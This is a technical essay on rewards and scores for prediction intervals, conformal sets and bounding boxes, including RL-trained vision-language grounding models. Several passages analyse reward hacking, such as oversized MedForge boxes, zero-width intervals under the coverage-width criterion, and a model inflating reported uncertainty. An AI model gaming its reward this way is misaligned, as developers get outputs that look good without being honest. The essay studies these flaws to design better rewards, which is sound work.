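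Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, tried another repair, which divides the length by the true standard deviation σ, so the penalty per unit of length falls as the noise grows. Kabaila proves that, with the right weight on a hit, the best report is exactly the usual t interval. A reward for a language model can't easily copy this, because σ would describe the model's own uncertainty, which the reward function doesn't observe. If the reward used a σ reported by the model, the model could reduce the penalty by exaggerating its uncertainty. The method is more practical for synthetic questions, where the developer knows how noisy the data are.

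Kabaila advises against using such losses elsewhere, arguing that volume and coverage are very different criteria. He prefers to minimise average length subject to a minimum coverage. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* objects to the linear loss for a related reason. Fixing λ also fixes the level, but people who publish error bars want to choose the level and tell readers what it is.

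### The coverage-width criterion

Energy forecasters took a different route. Around 2010 Abbas Khosravi and colleagues introduced the coverage-width criterion, which became common for intervals around electricity demand and wind power. It gives one penalty to a whole set of forecasts:

CWC = W × [1 + γ exp(−η(K − μ))].

W is the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, K is the share of outcomes inside their intervals, and μ is the nominal level. The switch γ is 1 if K is below μ and 0 otherwise, and η is a large constant, often 50 or more. The penalty depends only on width when K is at least μ, but grows exponentially as K falls below μ.

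The weakness is that the penalty is multiplied by W. If every interval has zero width, the whole penalty is zero, however poor the coverage, so an optimiser that finds this solution gets a perfect score for useless forecasts. Pierre Pinson and Julija Tastu published this criticism in 2014, in a discussion of two papers on wind-power forecasts. The intervals do have to be extremely narrow. With η = 50, μ = 0.9 and no hits at all, the bracket is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so an interval that is merely short still gets an enormous penalty.

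Adding the exponential term to W instead of multiplying W by it removes this solution. But the criterion still uses only the average coverage, so a forecaster can reach 90% without giving 90% intervals on every question. Suppose the forecaster's beliefs are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the questions and 4 on the other half. Honest 90% intervals have an average width of 8.2. The forecaster can minimize the average width at 90% average coverage by making the density equal at the ends of all the intervals, as under the linear charge. This gives 97% coverage on the easier questions and 83% on the harder ones, with an average width of 7.7.

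Other ways of combining the two measures can also favour short intervals too strongly. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* scores intervals with a formula modelled on the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, using coverage as recall and shortness as precision. It compares eleven methods for computing 95% confidence intervals from ten draws from an exponential distribution. The method with the best F1-style score covered the true mean only 84% of the time. The usual bootstrap t method covered it 94% of the time, but its intervals were almost twice as long and its score was about half as high.

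### No charge for size

If λ is zero, enlarging the report never lowers the reward, so reporting the whole space is always optimal. Some developers still use such a reward when the truth is a region, because they care more about locating the region than about getting its boundary right.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, did this for faked medical scans. They used image editors to add or remove lesions in chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, and trained a vision-language model to detect the edits. The model first gives a box around the suspicious area, then explains its reasoning, and finally judges whether the scan is real. After supervised training on 50,000 images, it went through reinforcement learning on 10,000 more. The box reward depends on the share of the true box M that the predicted box M̂ covers:

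K = |M ∩ M̂| / |M|, R_box = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(K − τ))).

The second formula is an S-shaped curve, with k setting its steepness and τ its midpoint. It gives little reward for slight overlaps and levels off for large ones. Chen and colleagues chose it over IoU because they cared more about the explanation referring to the right area than about precise edges. The other parts of the reward check the format and the verdict, so nothing penalises a large box. A box around the entire scan covers every possible forgery and earns the maximum R_box, regardless of the model's actual estimate.

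Chen and colleagues recognised this risk and checked the IoU of the boxes on 20,000 forged test images. The mean was 31.55% and the median 25.06%. About 27% of the boxes had an IoU above 50%, and 12% were above 75%. They conclude that the model's localisation is often coarse but that reward hacking does not dominate. They acknowledge that the reward could still allow oversized boxes and suggest adding a penalty for area.

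The figures rule out a model that usually boxes the whole scan. The forged area averages between 4% and 6% of the image, depending on the type of scan, so whole-image boxes would have a mean IoU of roughly 5%. Moderately oversized boxes are harder to exclude. A box that contains the entire forged region and has four times its area has an IoU of 25%, almost exactly the median. A box of the right size that covers only 40% of the region has the same IoU. The reward encourages the first kind of error and penalises the second, which is a localisation error. IoU alone can't distinguish them, but the average coverage K and the ratio of predicted to true area would.

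A comparison of training runs is also inconclusive. Mean IoU was 0.30 after supervised training alone, 0.29 after reinforcement learning without the box reward, and 0.31 with it. Chen and colleagues take the 0.02 difference as evidence that the box reward is essential for localisation. The difference is larger than sampling error on 20,000 test images, but it could be ordinary variation between training runs. The comparison does show that boxes didn't become much worse during this amount of training.

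One plausible reason they didn't is that the model had already learned from tight boxes, and reinforcement learning can reward only the boxes that the model samples. Another is that the S-shaped curve weakens the incentive to expand. With k = 10 and τ = 0.5, for instance, raising coverage from 50% to 80% adds 0.45 to the reward, but raising it from 80% to 100% adds only 0.04. The incentive never reverses, however, so longer training or more varied samples could still lead to larger boxes.

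The area penalty that Chen and colleagues suggest can make the empty set the best report again. Suppose the reward, without the S-shaped curve, is the share of the forgery covered minus 3 times the share of the scan that the box fills, and that a forgery covers 5% of the scan. If its location is certain, a tight box earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If it is equally likely to be in any of ten separate places, a box around one of them earns 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 on average, and larger boxes do no better. The best report is then no box, even if the scan is certain to be forged.

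The reward can instead be the area of overlap minus a charge of α for each unit of reported area. Fissler and colleagues show that this elicits all points whose probability of belonging to the region is at least α. For the ship in fog, the first 60 pixels certainly belong to the ship and the next 40 belong to it with a probability of 0.4, so the best length is 100 pixels if α is below 0.4 and 60 if it is above. Because α is a probability, it doesn't change with the units, and points that certainly belong to the region are always worth including. The best report can still be empty if no point's probability reaches α, as with the ten possible places when α is above 0.1.

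## Conformal prediction and rewards for small sets

A fixed penalty for set size can't hold coverage at 90%, because the best tradeoff between size and coverage changes from question to question. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced, handles coverage separately from the reward, so the reward only has to make the sets small. The developer trains the model by any method, then uses held-out data to work out how large its sets must be to reach that coverage.

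### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has three steps.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that grows as the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x less well. For a temperature forecast, the absolute error will do.
2. Compute the score of the true answer on n held-out examples and sort the results. Let q be the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
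3. For a new input x, report every answer whose score is at most q, so that C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

Suppose ten held-out forecasts were wrong by 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.8, 3.5 and 5.0 degrees. At the 90% level, 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 rounds up to 10, so q is the tenth error, 5.0. A new forecast of 17 degrees becomes an interval from 12 to 22. At the 80% level, the rank is 9 and the interval runs from 13.5 to 20.5. At the 95% level, the rank is 11, but there are only ten errors, so the interval has to be infinite.

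The method assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than 5.0 is at least 10/11, or 90.9%. In general, if there are no ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), even if the model is poor.

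The 90.9% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for independent data, coverage follows a beta distribution across these sets. With ten examples, about one calibration set in nine gives coverage below 80%. With a thousand, coverage is usually within two percentage points of 90%.

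A better score makes the sets smaller without changing the guarantee. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, tested this on seven tasks in which a system must keep the relevant passages of a document and drop the rest. They replaced hand-written scoring prompts with an average of several scores, each from a language model shown a different selection of worked examples. At the same coverage, the system kept up to about 50% less text.

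### Average and per-input coverage

At the other extreme, a useless predictor can get exactly 90% coverage by returning every possible outcome 90% of the time and the empty set the rest of the time.

An uninformative predictor can look better or worse depending on which coverage the developer measures. Per-input coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer for a given input, P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x), and average coverage is its mean over all inputs. Suppose that 90% of photographs are clear and 10% are foggy. A predictor that returns the whole image for every clear photograph and nothing for every foggy one has an average coverage of 90%, but its per-input coverage is 100% for clear photographs and zero for foggy ones. A predictor that instead chooses at random, returning the whole image with probability 90% and nothing otherwise, has a per-input coverage of 90% for every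 photograph. So meeting the coverage target on every input doesn't make a predictor's sets informative.

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes an everything-or-nothing predictor among its baselines as a check on coverage metrics. This predictor's flaw is immediately visible under a proper score. In an example from *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), the smallest radius that reaches the truth is always D/2. The quantile loss is αD/2 for a radius of D, (1 − α)D/2 for a radius of zero, and zero for the correct radius. At the 90% level, the everything-or-nothing predictor has an average loss of 0.09D per question, regardless of the number of questions.

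Ordinary conformal intervals have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the questions and 4 on the other half. A single margin of about 5.1 gives 90% coverage on average, but nearly 100% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones. One fix is to divide each error by the model's own estimate of its standard deviation before ranking. If those estimates are right, coverage is 90% on both halves. Another is to compute a separate quantile for each group. This guarantees coverage within each group, but at the 90% level it requires at least nine calibration examples per group.

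No such remedy works for every input when inputs vary continuously. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves this by slightly changing the data distribution so that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces a chosen input x paired with an arbitrary answer y. Whenever x appears, y is then the correct answer, so a procedure with guaranteed per-input coverage must include y at x at least 90% of the time. But if ε is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly look the same as before, so the procedure must also include y at x under the original distribution. This applies to every y, so for numerical answers the interval at x must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time, which is no better than tossing the coin. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by treating per-input coverage as average coverage over a much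 larger family of distributions.

These results limit what a developer can guarantee without assumptions about the data. A good model may still come close to 90% on every input.

### What a reward for small sets makes optimal

If calibration takes care of coverage, the obvious training objective is the average size of the calibrated set. For a classifier with K possible labels this is

E|C(X)| = E[Σ_y 1(s(X, y) ≤ q)].

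As with the coverage-width criterion, a predictor gets the smallest average set size for a given average coverage by listing every label whose probability is above a threshold shared by all inputs. Here, calibration sets that threshold. Suppose 80% of photographs are easy, with one label that is certain to be right. The other 20% are hard, with one label at a probability of 0.5 and five more at 0.1 each.

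| Rule | Coverage on easy photographs | Coverage on hard photographs | Average coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 100% | 50% | 90% | 1.0 |
| At least 90% on each | 100% | 90% | 98% | 1.8 |

The threshold rule gives one label for every photograph and meets the 90% requirement. A model that lists five labels for each hard photograph, as an honest 90% set requires, produces sets that are almost twice as large on average. Like the fixed penalty for size, this reward favours under-coverage where the model is most uncertain.

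Researchers call this conformal training. The indicator in the formula jumps from 0 to 1 and gives no gradient, so most versions replace it with a smooth curve such as 1/(1 + exp(−(q − s)/τ)). Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, found that the smoothed set size stayed far from the true size throughout training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They drop the smoothing and multiply the usual cross-entropy loss, −log f(y), by the rank of the true label, where rank 1 means the model gives it the highest probability. This gives more weight to mistakes that put the true label far down the list.

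Their headline result is a 21.38% mean reduction in set size at 90% coverage, taken over twelve combinations of dataset, network and score, each compared with the best rival method. The four combinations on Caltech-101, an image dataset with about a hundred classes, had reductions of 24% to 72%. The other eight had a mean reduction of about 6%, and in one of them the sets grew by nearly 7%.

Two of the Caltech-101 results have average set sizes of 0.96 and 0.94, so at least 4% and 6% of the sets must have been empty. An accurate classifier can return empty sets for some images and still reach the nominal 90% coverage, and doing so makes the average size as small as possible. The most likely label would have been more useful to a user on those images.

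The method's proven bound on set size is much looser than its measured results. Jia and colleagues prove that the average set size is at most the average rank plus K(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)). With 100 classes at the 90% level, the second term alone exceeds 90 labels, while the sets they measured on CIFAR-100 held two to four. They acknowledge that this term can be large but argue that it doesn't matter for training because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

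The rank weight also changes which probabilities are best to report. Plain cross-entropy is a proper score, so a model with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 in two labels minimizes its expected loss by reporting those numbers. Weighting by ranks 1 and 2 changes the expected loss to −0.7 log f − 2 × 0.3 log(1 − f), where f is the probability reported for the likelier label. The minimum is at f = 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. For beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.43, but reporting that would swap the ranks, so training holds the model near an even split. Calibration still gives the resulting sets their average coverage, but it doesn't restore the probabilities, so they can't be read as the model's beliefs.

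### Letting the model choose the level

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (*Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, 2026) let the coverage level vary by design. They imagine a doctor whose 99% set contains seven diagnoses and whose 98% set contains only three. Most doctors would prefer the shorter list, but standard conformal prediction doesn't let them choose the level after looking at the data.

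Their method trains a small neural network, which they call a coverage policy, to choose a miscoverage level α̃ for each input. They note that minimising set size alone leads the network to zero coverage. They therefore add a penalty and minimise the average of

size of the set + λ × α̃.

The best policy adds a label only if the label lowers the stated miscoverage by more than 1/λ, which is two percentage points when λ = 50. In the doctor's case, seven diagnoses at α̃ = 0.01 earn a higher reward than three at α̃ = 0.02 only if λ is above 400. Like the size penalty in a hit-or-miss reward, λ fixes the rate at which coverage trades against size. Coverage again depends on the input, but here the user sees the chosen level.

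That level comes with a looser guarantee than the usual one. Gauthier and colleagues build their sets from e-values, non-negative random quantities whose mean is at most 1, and obtain

E[P(miss | α̃) / α̃] ≤ 1.

The inequality only keeps the average ratio of the miss rate to the stated level at or below 1, so the miss rate can exceed the stated level on some inputs. If the policy states 1% on half the inputs and 20% on the rest, the inequality allows a 2% miss rate on the first half if the second half has no misses. This weaker guarantee holds even if α̃ depends on any of the data, so the developer can train the policy on the calibration examples, which would invalidate an ordinary conformal guarantee.

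On ten-class photographs with λ = 50 and 100 calibration images, the learned policy produced sets with a mean size of 1.30. E-value sets fixed at the policy's average level had a mean size of 1.42, and ordinary conformal sets at that level had a mean size of only 1.01. In this test, then, using e-values, which allow the level to vary, enlarged the sets more than varying the level shrank them. Gauthier and colleagues reply that ordinary conformal prediction gives no principled way to choose the level. For numerical answers scored by absolute error, the size of the set doesn't depend on the input, so their policy has nothing to adapt to.

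### Widening a box

For boxes, the score can be the smallest margin, in pixels, that would make the predicted box contain the true one. Calibration finds a margin large enough for 90% of held-out objects and adds it to every new predicted box.

The ship in fog shows how much using the same margin on every side can enlarge a box. Suppose the ship is 20 pixels high and the model always predicts the 60-pixel box, which has the highest expected IoU. This box needs no margin to cover a short ship and 40 pixels to cover a long one. Since 40% of ships are long, the 90% margin is 40 pixels. Adding it on all four sides produces a box of 140 by 100 pixels, seven times the area of the long ship. Adjusting each side separately moves only the stern end and gives a box of 100 by 20 pixels, which fits the long ship exactly. *TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for objects in space, uses separate corrections of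 this kind, which may also move a side inwards.

Correcting each side of a box separately weakens the guarantee for the whole box. If each side has a 10% chance of missing, up to 40% of boxes could have at least one side wrong, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. A 90% guarantee for the box requires 97.5% for each side. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) reports that boxes with fixed margins and a 60% guarantee had actual coverage of 72% to 75% on three sets of driving images. Coverage exceeded the guarantee because errors on different sides tend to occur together.

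They also compared fixed margins with margins scaled by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty. On the KITTI dataset, scaling raised the IoU between the widened box and the true one from 75% to 80% and lowered the interval score by 18%. Coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still well above the guarantee. A related test also predicted a set of classes. With scaled margins, halving the permitted miss rate per side raised coverage from 76% to 88% but cut IoU from 77% to 70%. Judging the widened boxes by IoU alone would therefore favor those with less coverage.

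A weaker guarantee allows much smaller boxes. Conformal risk control replaces the miss with any bounded loss L that can't increase as the margin λ grows, and picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend this to detectors, which must first decide how many boxes to keep. Their method sets the confidence cut-off, then the margin and the set of class labels, with a guarantee that accounts for the dependence between the steps.

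They tried two losses that define coverage differently. The first is the share of objects not wholly inside their box, and the second is the average share of each object's area left outside. With the DETR detector and a 5% limit on the loss, the best configuration made boxes about 2.5 times as large in area under the first loss and about 12% larger under the second. With the YOLOv8 detector and a looser limit of 10%, boxes became about 15 and 6.6 times as large, respectively.

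A guarantee that limits only the average fraction left out permits a systematic error. The 76-pixel box for the foggy ship leaves out less than 10% of the ship on average, but it cuts off the stern of every long ship. This error may be acceptable for counting ships, but not for steering around them.

Even these factors come from the best settings. Across hundreds of configurations, Andéol and colleagues found a heavy tail of boxes as large as the image and class sets with dozens of labels. Faulty annotations contribute to this. If the recorded box sometimes surrounds a whole herd when the detector correctly boxes one zebra, calibration has to enlarge the predicted boxes to allow for the herd.

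### Should calibration carry the coverage?

Conformal prediction has strong advantages. Its guarantee holds for a finite number of examples and for any model, including one trained on a bad reward. Moving from 90% to 95% coverage requires a new quantile but no retraining. Calibration can also correct intervals from a model that doesn't adjust them to the requested level, as it did for most of the intervals in FermiEval. It works well with a proper reward too, since the margin calibration adds is close to zero if the model's 90% intervals are already honest.

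The main objection is that the data may shift after calibration. If forecast errors are normal and their standard deviation rises by half, 90% intervals cover only 73% of outcomes, and the procedure gives no warning. Ries and colleagues tested a detector on a different set of driving scenes from the one it was trained on, and coverage stayed above the guaranteed level. But they calibrated on images from the new set, so the test does not show what happens when the calibration data are out of date.

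Reusing calibration data in training makes prediction intervals too narrow. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the calibration answers makes no errors on them, so the margin is zero and new intervals shrink to single points. Reinforcement learning makes this harder to avoid because each update changes the model and makes the old quantile out of date.

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) recalibrate repeatedly during training and use conformal sets to decide how many answers GRPO should sample for each problem. Sampling stops when the set contains a single answer, and they report 49% to 70% fewer samples at the same accuracy. The reward is still only correctness. Their reported runs used the same calibration scores to set both the miscoverage level and the quantile, which breaks the assumption that the level is fixed in advance. They recommend splitting the calibration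 set in two and found that this changed the number of samples for fewer than 4% of problems. The conformal guarantee also assumes a fixed model, but here the thresholds affect what the model learns next.

Calibration can't supply correct answers that the model never produces. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) build answer sets by sampling a fixed number of responses and keeping the more reliable ones. If all the samples are wrong on 15% of questions, even keeping every sample gives only 85% coverage, so no threshold can reach 90%. Li, Hu and colleagues therefore estimate the minimum risk from held-out questions before guaranteeing a coverage level. Fayyazi and colleagues set their target below the model's solve rate. When the model solves 40% of problems at full budget, they aim for only about 35%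 coverage.

On balance, calibration is the better tool for average coverage when fresh, representative examples are available. It is a poor substitute for an honest model on individual inputs, because the information about which inputs are hard has to come from the model's score. A model rewarded only for small sets can raise its reward by distorting that information.

### Acting on a prediction set

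A set with guaranteed coverage still doesn't tell its user what to do. One rule, which Kiyani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to choose the action whose worst loss inside the set is smallest. It is optimal for someone who cares only about a 1 − α share of outcomes. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider someone who cares about the expected loss, including the cases that the set misses. If all that is known is that the set S holds at least 1 − α of the probability, the worst possible expected loss of an action a is

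L(a) = ℓ_in(a) + α × max(0, ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a)),

where ℓ_in and ℓ_out are the largest losses inside and outside the set. The worst case puts 1 − α of the probability on the most harmful outcome inside and the remaining α on the most harmful one outside. The best action minimises L(a).

Suppose a 95% set for a child's rash contains two harmless conditions and leaves out meningitis. Sending the child home has a loss of 1 if the condition is harmless and 100 if it is meningitis. Ordering a test has a loss of 4 if the condition is harmless and 5 if it is meningitis. Under Kiyani and colleagues' rule, which uses only the losses for conditions in the set, the doctor sends the child home. The new rule also allows for a 5% chance of meningitis. The worst expected loss is then 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95 for going home and 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.05 for the test, so the doctor should order the test. With a 99%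 set, the losses are 1.99 and 4.01, and the child can go home. The right action therefore depends on the set's nominal level as well as the diagnoses in it, so the doctor needs to know both.

The derivation assumes that coverage holds for each patient, which no procedure can guarantee without assumptions. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to sets whose coverage holds only on average. They find fewer critical mistakes in tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, mainly where errors outside the set have serious consequences.

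They also ask which sets lead to the best decisions. They minimise the average of L for the best action, subject to average coverage of at least 1 − α, and let coverage differ between patients. The best sets put more coverage where it most reduces the worst expected loss, rather than where it adds the fewest labels. A patient for whom every action is safe may then get a set with low coverage. This is sensible for choosing a treatment, but it misleads a reader who thinks the set has a 90% chance of containing that patient's true label.

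## Overlap rewards for a single bounding box

Conformal margins adjust a box after training. During training, developers usually reward a single box with its IoU plus a point for using the required format, as Shen and colleagues do. Every well-formed answer earns the same format point, so once a model has learned the format, only the IoU determines which box gets the highest reward.

### Results with the standard reward

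In 2025, Shen and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, on the three RefCOCO datasets, where each request describes an object by its position or appearance. Accuracy on such tasks is conventionally the share of predicted boxes whose IoU with the annotated box exceeds 0.5. After 600 training steps, accuracy on RefCOCO rose from 88.7% to about 90.6%. It rose more on LISA-Grounding, from 56.5% to 63.1%, where requests take some inference, such as working out which footballer is the goalkeeper. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training data lowered LISA-Grounding accuracy to 54.8%.

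Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding*, trained the same model four times with the same kind of reward. Mean accuracy on LISA-Grounding was 65.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the gain was not due to chance in a single run. But a larger model, InternVL3-8B, fell from 93.0% to 91.7% on RefCOCO's validation images, so the gain isn't universal.

More recent systems do better. In *EGM*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on written reasoning, then trained it with a reward that is half IoU and half a bonus for an IoU above 0.5. Average accuracy over eight RefCOCO test splits rose from 87.8% to 91.4%, slightly above the 90.5% of a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters. These figures are labelled "IoU" in the abstract, but they are percentages of boxes that pass the 0.5 threshold, so they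 are a weak measure of how tightly the boxes fit.

Zhan and colleagues also used three commercial models to explain the failures of a small model, InternVL-3-8B. These judges attributed 47% to 63% of the failures to a complicated request in a scene with several similar objects. In many of these cases, InternVL had boxed the wrong chair or girl rather than misplacing an edge. The judges' estimates of how often the annotation was at fault varied widely, at 0.6%, 11% and 28%.

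### One uncertain edge

Suppose the model knows three edges of an object and is unsure of the fourth, so that only the length u is unknown. If it reports a length x, then

IoU = min(x, u) / max(x, u) = exp(−|ln x − ln u|).

Only the ratio of the two lengths matters. A box half as long as the object scores 0.5, and so does a box twice as long. Setting the derivative of the expected IoU to zero gives a condition for the best length:

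E[(u/x) · 1(u < x)] = E[(x/u) · 1(u > x)].

At the best reported length, the cases where the object is shorter than the report contribute as much to the expected IoU as the cases where it is longer. When the uncertainty is small, IoU is close to 1 − |ln x − ln u|, an absolute error on the log scale, so the best report is approximately the median. If the belief is symmetric on the log scale with a single peak, the median is exactly the best report, however wide the belief is.

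If the length is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, the condition becomes 1/2 − 1/(8x²) = ln(1.5/x), so x ≈ 1.025.

| Reported length | Chance of containing the whole object | Expected IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.73 |
| 1.025 | 52% | 0.78 |
| 1.4 | 90% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0.67 |

If a user asked for a box with a 90% chance of holding the whole object, the box would need a length of 1.4, and a model that gave this answer would lose 0.07 in expected reward. The best report also carries no information about spread. If the length were uniform between 0.9 and 1.1, a range one fifth as wide, the best report would be 1.000, and the box would look almost the same as the one for the wider range.

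With all four edges uncertain, coverage falls much further. For small errors,

IoU ≈ 1 − (|e_left| + |e_right|)/width − (|e_top| + |e_bottom|)/height,

where each e is the distance between a reported edge and the true one. The best report puts every edge at its median, so each has an even chance of falling short of the object. If the errors are independent, the box contains the whole object with a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. The average share of the object inside the box is still high, since each edge cuts off only a little. A developer who measures coverage by area would therefore see nothing wrong.

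This uncertainty is unavoidable in amodal grounding, one of the tasks Zhan and colleagues study, in which the model must box an entire object, including any hidden parts. They suggest uses in robotics and in driving, where a car may emerge from behind an obstacle. Their training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on this task from 71.4% to 73.9%. But if the hidden end of a car could be anywhere within a range, the IoU half of the reward favours a central guess, and the real car will extend beyond that guess about half the time. A planner that must keep clear of the car instead needs an outer limit on how far the car could extend.

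### A choice between candidates

The belief may also consist of a few distinct boxes. Take two nested candidates with areas a and b, where a is the smaller and has probability p. A report that contains the smaller box, lies inside the larger one and has area x earns

E[IoU] = p × a/x + (1 − p) × x/b.

This function of x is convex, so its maximum is at one of the two ends. The smaller box's expected reward exceeds the larger one's by (2p − 1)(1 − a/b), which is positive exactly when p is above one half. The best report is therefore always the more likely candidate, not a box of intermediate size. For the ship in fog, a tiny change in p around 0.5 moves the best length from 60 to 100 pixels.

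A third candidate can change this. The same arithmetic applies to video, where the region is a span of time and IoU compares seconds instead of pixels. Suppose a user asks when someone makes tea. The action clearly starts when the person fills the kettle, but annotators might end it when the water boils, when the person pours it, or when they serve the cup. These endings give spans of 50, 70 and 100 seconds, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The expected IoU is 0.743 for reporting 50 seconds, 0.766 for 70 and 0.740 for 100. The 70-second span is the best report even though it is the least likely, because it overlaps well with both of the others. It contains the whole action 60% of the time. For any number of nested candidates, the expected IoU is convex between neighbouring sizes, so the best report always matches one of the candidates.

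When the candidates are separate objects, such as two men in white shirts, the expected reward for a box around one man is the probability that he is the right one. If the men are the same size, a box around both earns at most 0.5, which is no more than the expected reward for a box around the more likely man. The IoU reward therefore trains the model to pick one man and leave out the other, even when the odds are 51 to 49.

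### Can a model game IoU?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that IoU is hard to game because the only way to increase overlap with the true box is to locate the object better. Verma adds that the code must guard against malformed boxes, whose right edge is left of their left edge, because they could be assigned a negative area. In one of Verma's runs on RefCOCO, mean IoU rose from 0.32 to 0.88 in 44 steps, then fell to 0.79 by step 84.

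The argument works for a known box, but an uncertain model maximises the average IoU over possible boxes. In the uniform example, shortening the reported box from 1.4 to 1.025 raises the expected IoU from 0.71 to 0.78, even though the model is only reporting a different part of the same belief about the object.

*Center-Aware Detection with Swin-Based Co-DETR Framework for Cervical Cytology* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that detects cells in Pap smears. Every annotated box in the dataset measures exactly 100 by 100 pixels, so only the centre is unknown. Kong and colleagues discard the detector's predicted sizes and make every box 101.5 by 101.5 pixels. They reason that the extra 0.75 pixels on each side absorb small errors in the centre, which they put at about 1 to 1.5 pixels, and they state that 101.5 maximises the expected IoU.

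This is easy to check along one axis. Let w be the true width, γ the padding on each side and Δ the error in the centre. If |Δ| is below γ, the padded box contains the whole true width, and the IoU is w/(w + 2γ). If |Δ| is larger, the IoU is (w + γ − |Δ|)/(w + γ + |Δ|). Both are close to

1 − 2 × max(γ, |Δ|)/w.

So padding gives only a tiny second-order gain in IoU when the error exceeds the padding, and it lowers the IoU when the error is smaller. With an error of 1.25 pixels on both axes, padding to 101.5 raises the IoU from 0.9515 to 0.9518. With no error, it lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.971. Padding therefore helps only if errors are rarely smaller than γ.

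Real errors are often close to zero. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ on each axis, the best padding is about σ²/w. For σ = 1.25 this is 0.016 pixels a side, which gives a box of 100.03 pixels. Padding by 0.75 pixels a side gives a box of 101.5 pixels, with an expected IoU of about 95.5%, compared with 96.1% at 100 pixels. That much padding would be best only if σ were roughly 9 pixels.

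Yet in the competition, the change raised mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.611 to 0.634 for the main model and by 0.006 to 0.018 for five others. The most likely reason is that the fixed size replaced noisy predicted sizes, which Kong and colleagues describe as a separate problem. They didn't publish a run with boxes of exactly 100 pixels, so their results can't distinguish the benefit of a constant size from that of the extra 1.5 pixels. The centre errors may also have been much larger than they estimated.

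Even with this padding, the box is too small to be a safe outer limit. With σ = 1.25, a box of 101.5 pixels contains the whole annotated square only about 20% of the time. The box would have to be about 105 pixels to contain it 90% of the time.

### Thresholds

A reward of one point when the IoU exceeds a threshold t, and nothing otherwise, matches how benchmarks measure accuracy. With one uncertain edge, the box passes when |ln x − ln u| is below ln(1/t). This is the hit-or-miss reward for an interval of fixed length on the log scale, so the best report is the log-scale midpoint of the most probable interval of length 2 ln(1/t). For the object whose length is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, the results depend heavily on t.

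| Reward | Best length | Chance of containing the whole object |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1.025 | 52% |
| IoU above 0.5 | anything from 0.75 to 1 | 25–50% |
| IoU above 0.75 | 1.125 | 62.5% |
| IoU above 0.9 | 1.35 | 85% |
| Half IoU, half bonus for IoU above 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

At the 0.5 threshold, a range of lengths is certain to pass, and the reward is the same for all of them. The strict thresholds lead to long boxes because the tolerance is proportional to the box's length, so a longer box passes for a wider range of true lengths. The 85% in the fourth row is a by-product of this example's flat belief, not a chosen level, and the box passes only 28.5% of the time.

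Thresholds can also make a compromise the best report. For the ship of 60 or 100 pixels, any box between 50 and 120 pixels is certain to have an IoU above 0.5. If the threshold is 0.7, any box between 70 and about 86 pixels is certain to pass, although it matches neither possible ship. Zhan and colleagues' mixed reward has the same effect when the candidates are further apart. Suppose the ship is 40 pixels long with probability 0.6 and 100 pixels long otherwise. A 40-pixel box has an expected IoU of 0.76 and passes 60% of the time, so its mixed reward is 0.68. A box just over 50 pixels has a lower expected IoU, 0.68, but always passes, so its mixed reward is 0.84.

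Developers also choose thresholds to suit training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a loose threshold gives nearly full reward to boxes only roughly placed around the target, while a strict one leaves few answers with any reward. In addition to IoU, they reward edges that lie within a tolerance of 10% of the annotated box's diagonal, kept between 3 and 10 pixels. Mixing in plain IoU, as Zhan and colleagues do, also restores differences in reward between answers on the same side of the threshold.

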